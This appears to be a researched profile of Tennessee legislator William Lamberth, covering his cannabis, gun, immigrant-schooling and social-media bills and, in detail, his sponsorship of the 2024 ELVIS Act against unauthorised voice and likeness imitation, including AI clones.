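Lamberth has opposed looser cannabis laws since before he became majority leader. In 2016 Memphis and Nashville let police issue small civil fines for possessing a little marijuana. The next year the legislature overrode both cities with House Bill 173. NORML, which campaigns to legalise the drug, lists Lamberth as a sponsor of the bill and records his vote for it.

He then turned to hemp, a form of cannabis that federal law had legalised in 2018 if it contained no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating compound in marijuana. Manufacturers used legal hemp to make other intoxicating products, such as delta-8 THC gummies. Lamberth tried to outlaw most of these in 2022 and failed. In 2023 he sponsored a compromise that kept them legal but taxed them, licensed sellers and barred sales to anyone under 21. His stricter 2025 law banned products containing THCA,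 which turns into delta-9 THC when smoked, and gave regulation of the rest to the state's alcohol commission from January 2026. Hemp businesses said the state was destroying shops and farms it had only just licensed.

He has been more lenient where a drug law put users at risk. In 2022 he was the House sponsor of a law that stopped treating fentanyl test strips as drug paraphernalia, except for people who use them in selling drugs. The strips let users check other drugs for fentanyl before taking them. The legislature initially limited the change to three years.

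### The special session of August 2023

After the Covenant School shooting, Lee called legislators back to Nashville for a session on public safety. Lamberth filed eight bills, which WPLN News summarised. One required schools to have alarm procedures that distinguish a fire or storm from an active shooter. Another told courts to notify police when a person leaves court-ordered psychiatric care. The others dealt with stalking victims, children's autopsy records, DNA samples from people under arrest, mental health coverage, court records and gun storage.

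Two of the eight became law. House Bill 7012 provides free gun locks on request and exempts gun safes from sales tax. House Bill 7013 gives court clerks 72 hours, instead of 30 days, to report the outcome of a criminal case to the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, which runs background checks on gun buyers. Faster reports help the bureau catch buyers whom the law already bars from owning a gun.

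None of Lamberth's bills would have expanded the list of people barred from having guns. Many Covenant parents and most Democrats had asked for that, and in the spring Lee himself had proposed letting judges temporarily remove guns from people they found dangerous. Republican legislators saw his proposal as a threat to gun rights and did not take it up.

### The challenge to *Plyler v. Doe*

In 2025 Lamberth sponsored House Bill 793, which would let Tennessee school districts refuse to enroll students who cannot show that they live in the United States legally, or charge them tuition. The bill was designed to conflict with *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that denied school funding for children who were in the country illegally. Bo Watson, a Republican from the Chattanooga area, sponsored it in the Senate.

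Lamberth argues that the Court decided *Plyler* wrongly and that today's justices would probably reverse it. Lower courts have to follow the precedent, so a state that wants it overturned must pass a law that conflicts with it and then defend that law on appeal. He also points to the cost of teaching these students, which is uncertain because Tennessee schools do not generally record immigration status.

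Opponents reply with the reasoning in *Plyler*. Justice William Brennan wrote for a 5–4 majority that children do not choose to enter the country illegally, and that denying them an education would punish them for their parents' conduct and leave them at a lasting disadvantage. Opponents add that these families already help pay for schools through sales tax, on which Tennessee relies heavily because it does not tax wages. The legislature's analysts also warned that the bill could put about $1.1 billion a year in federal education money at risk.

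The Senate passed its version 19–13 in April 2025, a narrow margin in a chamber with only six Democrats. Later that month, Lamberth paused the bill in a House subcommittee so the state could ask the federal government whether Tennessee would lose the money. The House had not passed the bill when the 2025 session ended. Any version still unpassed at the end of the two-year General Assembly would have to be refiled in 2027.

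## Sponsoring the ELVIS Act

The ELVIS Act of 2024 passed both chambers without a single vote against it, far more easily than Lamberth's disputed bills. It was an administration bill, which Governor Lee announced on January 10, 2024, at a historic recording studio in Nashville. The two majority leaders sponsored it, Lamberth as House Bill 2091 and Jack Johnson, his partner on several earlier bills, in the Senate. In *Tennessee First in the Nation to Address AI Impact on Music Industry* (Tennessee Governor's Office, 2024), Lamberth said he was "incredibly proud to carry this legislation". According to the same announcement, the state's music industry supports more than 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion of economic output.

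### The music industry's part

The music industry became alarmed in April 2023, when a TikTok user called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI vocals that sounded like Drake and The Weeknd. It went viral before streaming services removed it.

Gebre Waddell may have written the first draft of a legislative response to AI. He runs Sound Credit, a Memphis company that catalogs who worked on recordings. He told the Memphis Flyer that the idea came up at a party for hip-hop's 50th anniversary, where guests were worried about AI. To build momentum for a federal law, he suggested adding AI language to one state's law on the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. He wrote a draft and showed it to others over Zoom. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, soon drafted its own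 version.

Most of this account comes from Waddell himself, but it is plausible. He was national secretary/treasurer of the Recording Academy, which backed the bill, and chaired the Tennessee Entertainment Commission, so he had contacts in both the industry and state government. Justin Pearson, a Memphis Democrat, also credited him during the House debate.

It is less clear how much of Waddell's draft survived. The final law amends an existing statute, as he planned, but MultiState pointed out that it never specifically mentions artificial intelligence. It also lets record companies sue over imitations of their artists, which benefits the RIAA's members. Waddell seems to have proposed the approach early, while the RIAA probably had more influence on the wording. The Memphis Flyer's account does not mention Lamberth taking part in the drafting.

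RIAA head Mitch Glazier acted as the de facto master of ceremonies at the announcement and spent nearly five minutes naming the companies and musicians present, according to WPLN's *Tennessee proposal aims to protect musicians from AI voice impersonation*. On February 27, industry groups brought artists and songwriters to the Capitol to lobby legislators, the Gospel Music Association (2024) reported. Lamberth therefore had the support of an organised campaign as well as the governor.

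### What the law changed

Tennessee passed its Personal Rights Protection Act in 1984, largely to let Elvis Presley's heirs control the use of his name and image. The law did not mention voices. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) renamed the law and gave every individual a property right in their voice. Its definition of voice covers any sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated.

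The act also created two new grounds for a lawsuit. A person can sue anyone who makes their voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it. They can also sue anyone who knowingly distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice, photograph or likeness without authorisation.

| | 1984 law | ELVIS Act |
|---|---|---|
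| What it protects | Name, photograph and likeness | The same, plus voice |
| Uses it covers | Advertising, merchandise and fundraising | The same, plus making an unauthorised voice or likeness public for any purpose |
| Liability for tools | None specified | Tools made mainly to produce a particular person's voice, photograph or likeness |
| News and sports coverage | Exempt | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects it |
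| Record companies | No specific right to sue | Can sue if they have an exclusive contract with the artist |

Other exceptions cover criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. Films may portray real people unless the makers deliberately give the false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. All these exceptions apply only as far as the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects the use.

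A violation can also be a misdemeanor punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail and a fine of up to $2,500, according to *First-of-Its-Kind AI Law Addresses Deep Fakes and Voice Clones* (Bailey and Pinkins, 2024). The right lasts for at least ten years after death and continues while heirs keep using it commercially. The act counts the sale of old recordings as use, so the heirs of a singer whose records stay on sale could hold the right indefinitely.

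Supporters called the law the first of its kind. Bailey and Pinkins noted that California already protected voices and that Tennessee's law was new in expressly targeting AI imitations.

### Lamberth's case for the bill

Lamberth made his fullest public argument before the House Commerce Committee on February 27. He said listeners need only the first few bars of a song to recognise Elvis, Willie Nelson or Dolly Parton. "Their voice is distinctive," he said. "It's their art." According to the Nashville Scene, he said the core of the bill was protecting those voices from "some robot somewhere or another stealing their art" and making money from it.

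When Lee signed the act on March 21, Lamberth emphasized jobs more. In a statement in *PHOTOS* (Tennessee Governor's Office, 2024), he supported "the responsible advancement of this technology" but said it must not threaten "the future livelihood of an entire industry". He also called the law an important step in "maintaining public trust" and protecting consumers.

Lamberth's two arguments, one about art and the other about livelihoods, support different laws. If a voice belongs to the singer as art, an imitation wrongs the singer even when nobody loses money. The argument about livelihoods is strongest when a clone competes with the artist's own work, as a fake single does. Lamberth combined the two when he described the core of the bill, where he spoke of stealing art and then profiting from it. The enacted text is broader than his description because it applies to imitations by people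 as well as by machines, and its new grounds for a lawsuit do not require anyone to have made money.

He also spoke mostly about stars and their industry, though the right belongs to everyone. But Natalie Grant, a Christian singer who testified at the same hearing, called voice cloning "a human problem that affects us all" and said it terrified her that someone could use her face to promote a message she opposes.

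### Objections from film and technology companies

Film and television companies objected that the rights were too broad. Bailey and Pinkins reported that the companies feared having to seek approval from every real person portrayed in a film or show. The Motion Picture Association testified against the bill in a House subcommittee.

The exception for films may not answer this objection. In *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk*, Jennifer Rothman (2024), a law professor who studies the right of publicity, pointed out that the 1984 law exempted news and sports coverage outright. Under the new wording, a court must first decide whether the First Amendment protects the use. A filmmaker who can prove that would have a constitutional defense anyway, so the exception adds little certainty.

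Jessie Richard of the RIAA defended this approach before the House subcommittee on February 13. She said opponents who wanted "categorical exemptions" were trying to permit uses that the First Amendment does not protect, according to *LANDMARK ELVIS ACT BUILDS MOMENTUM IN TENNESSSEE HOUSE* (2024), published by the Nashville songwriters' association NSAI. A blanket exemption for films could have let a studio add a cloned performance without consent, but the bill already excluded films that pass off a fake as an authentic recording. That condition would have met much of Richard's concern without making the producer of an ordinary biographical film argue constitutional law.

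TechNet, a technology trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Amazon, opposed the bill as drafted because it considered the language too broad. *The ELVIS Act* (2024), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, warned that social media and streaming services could face lawsuits over imitations on their platforms. The knowledge requirement gives them some protection, since a service that does not know about an unauthorised clone should not be liable, but Rothman cautioned that courts might presume knowledge in some situations.

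AI developers' liability under the act depends largely on a tool's "primary purpose or function", which the act does not define. An app sold for imitating one named singer would clearly be covered. A general voice generator is harder to classify because it can imitate that singer on request but also has many other uses. Read literally, the act might not cover the generator, even though it can clone far more people's voices. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, expected that courts would have to examine each company's services separately.

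Lawyers also disagree about whether a use has to be commercial. Davis Wright Tremaine treated "commercial exploitation" as still critical to a claim. Latham & Watkins found no explicit commercial requirement in the two new grounds for a lawsuit, and Rothman reaches the same conclusion in *Tennessee*, a summary of state law in the Right of Publicity Roadmap. The wording supports the second reading, since the act mentions advertising and sales only in the older provision.

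*Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections* (Fowler and Fowler, 2025) presented the act as a model for federal legislation. Fowler and Fowler argued that existing law lets anyone release a convincing imitation of a famous singer without consent or legal consequences. Rothman thought Tennessee's judge-made law probably protected voices already, but she still called the act's addition of voices useful and uncontroversial. She criticized its other changes.

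### Passage

Despite the objections, the House passed the bill 93–0 on March 4, 2024, and the Senate passed it 30–0 three days later. Bailey and Pinkins reported that it became law "without material amendment".

Legislators said they did not mean the bill to apply to cover bands. But the text has no specific exception for them, and a court would look first at the wording.

The enacted bill lists 43 other House members from both parties as sponsors, including Justin Jones and Gloria Johnson, two of the three Democrats Lamberth had supported expelling the year before. Members of both parties could defend a popular local industry by supporting the bill, and its main opponents were companies based largely outside the state.

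### The first lawsuits

The act took effect on July 1, 2024, and courts had issued no opinions on it a year later, according to IP Law Group's *From Graceland to Capitol Hill* (2025). Johnny Cash's estate brought one of the first major cases on November 25, 2025. Curcio's *Johnny Cash Estate Sues Coca-Cola Over Alleged Unauthorized Vocal Imitation* (2025) reports that the estate sued Coca-Cola in federal court in Nashville over a television commercial shown during college football games.

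The singer in the commercial was human. The estate alleges that Coca-Cola hired Shawn Barker, a professional Cash impersonator, without seeking the estate's approval, according to The Law Reporters' *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coca-Cola for Illegal Use of Voice Impersonator* (2025). The lawsuit confirms one of the lawyers' predictions, that people would use a law promoted as a response to AI against human soundalikes.

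The estate's lawsuit is a poor test of the other objections because a court could decide it under the older rule on advertising, which now covers voices, without ruling on films, platforms or AI tools. Early coverage describes only the complaint, and it is unclear whether a judge has since ruled on the claims.

The legislature does not appear to have revised the act either. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a survey of Tennessee law updated that May, describes the act's original provisions and mentions no amendment. The disputes over films and AI developers have changed little since Lamberth sponsored the bill.

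### His record on other AI questions

Lamberth's known public statements on AI date from the ELVIS Act campaign and concern the imitation of performers. He has no known public position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or on how chatbots may affect children who confide in them.

In 2024 Lamberth also sponsored the Protecting Kids from Social Media Act, which requires social media companies to verify users' ages. It is not an AI law, but it shows that he is willing to regulate technology companies to protect children online.

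In 2025 Tennessee passed the Preventing Deepfake Images Act, which lets people sue over sexually explicit AI images of them that someone discloses without their consent. Victims can claim $150,000 instead of proving their losses. The law addresses impersonation outside entertainment, but Lamberth's role in it is unclear.

Other legislators led the work on chatbot legislation in 2026. The Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Research Plan* (2026) describes four bills. One became a law against presenting a chatbot as a qualified mental health professional. The legislature turned two others, by Representatives Harold Love and Mary Littleton, into requests for studies. Littleton's bill would originally have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI system in ways that might lead it to encourage suicide.

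The fourth, House Bill 1898, sponsored by Republican Representative Jason Zachary, would have gone much further than the ELVIS Act. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for reducing "catastrophic risks", and companies to publish child safety policies for chatbots that minors were likely to use. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state. Amendments limited the bill to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and to chatbots with at least a million monthly users, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). The Trump administration opposed many state AI laws but had made exceptions for some that protected children.

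LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that the House passed the bill 94–0 on April 16, 2026. Lamberth therefore did not vote against it, but the total does not show whether he voted for it or missed the vote. Even a vote in favor would be weak evidence of his views, because the Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, and House members could support the bill knowing that it might never become law. The bill did not pass the Senate.
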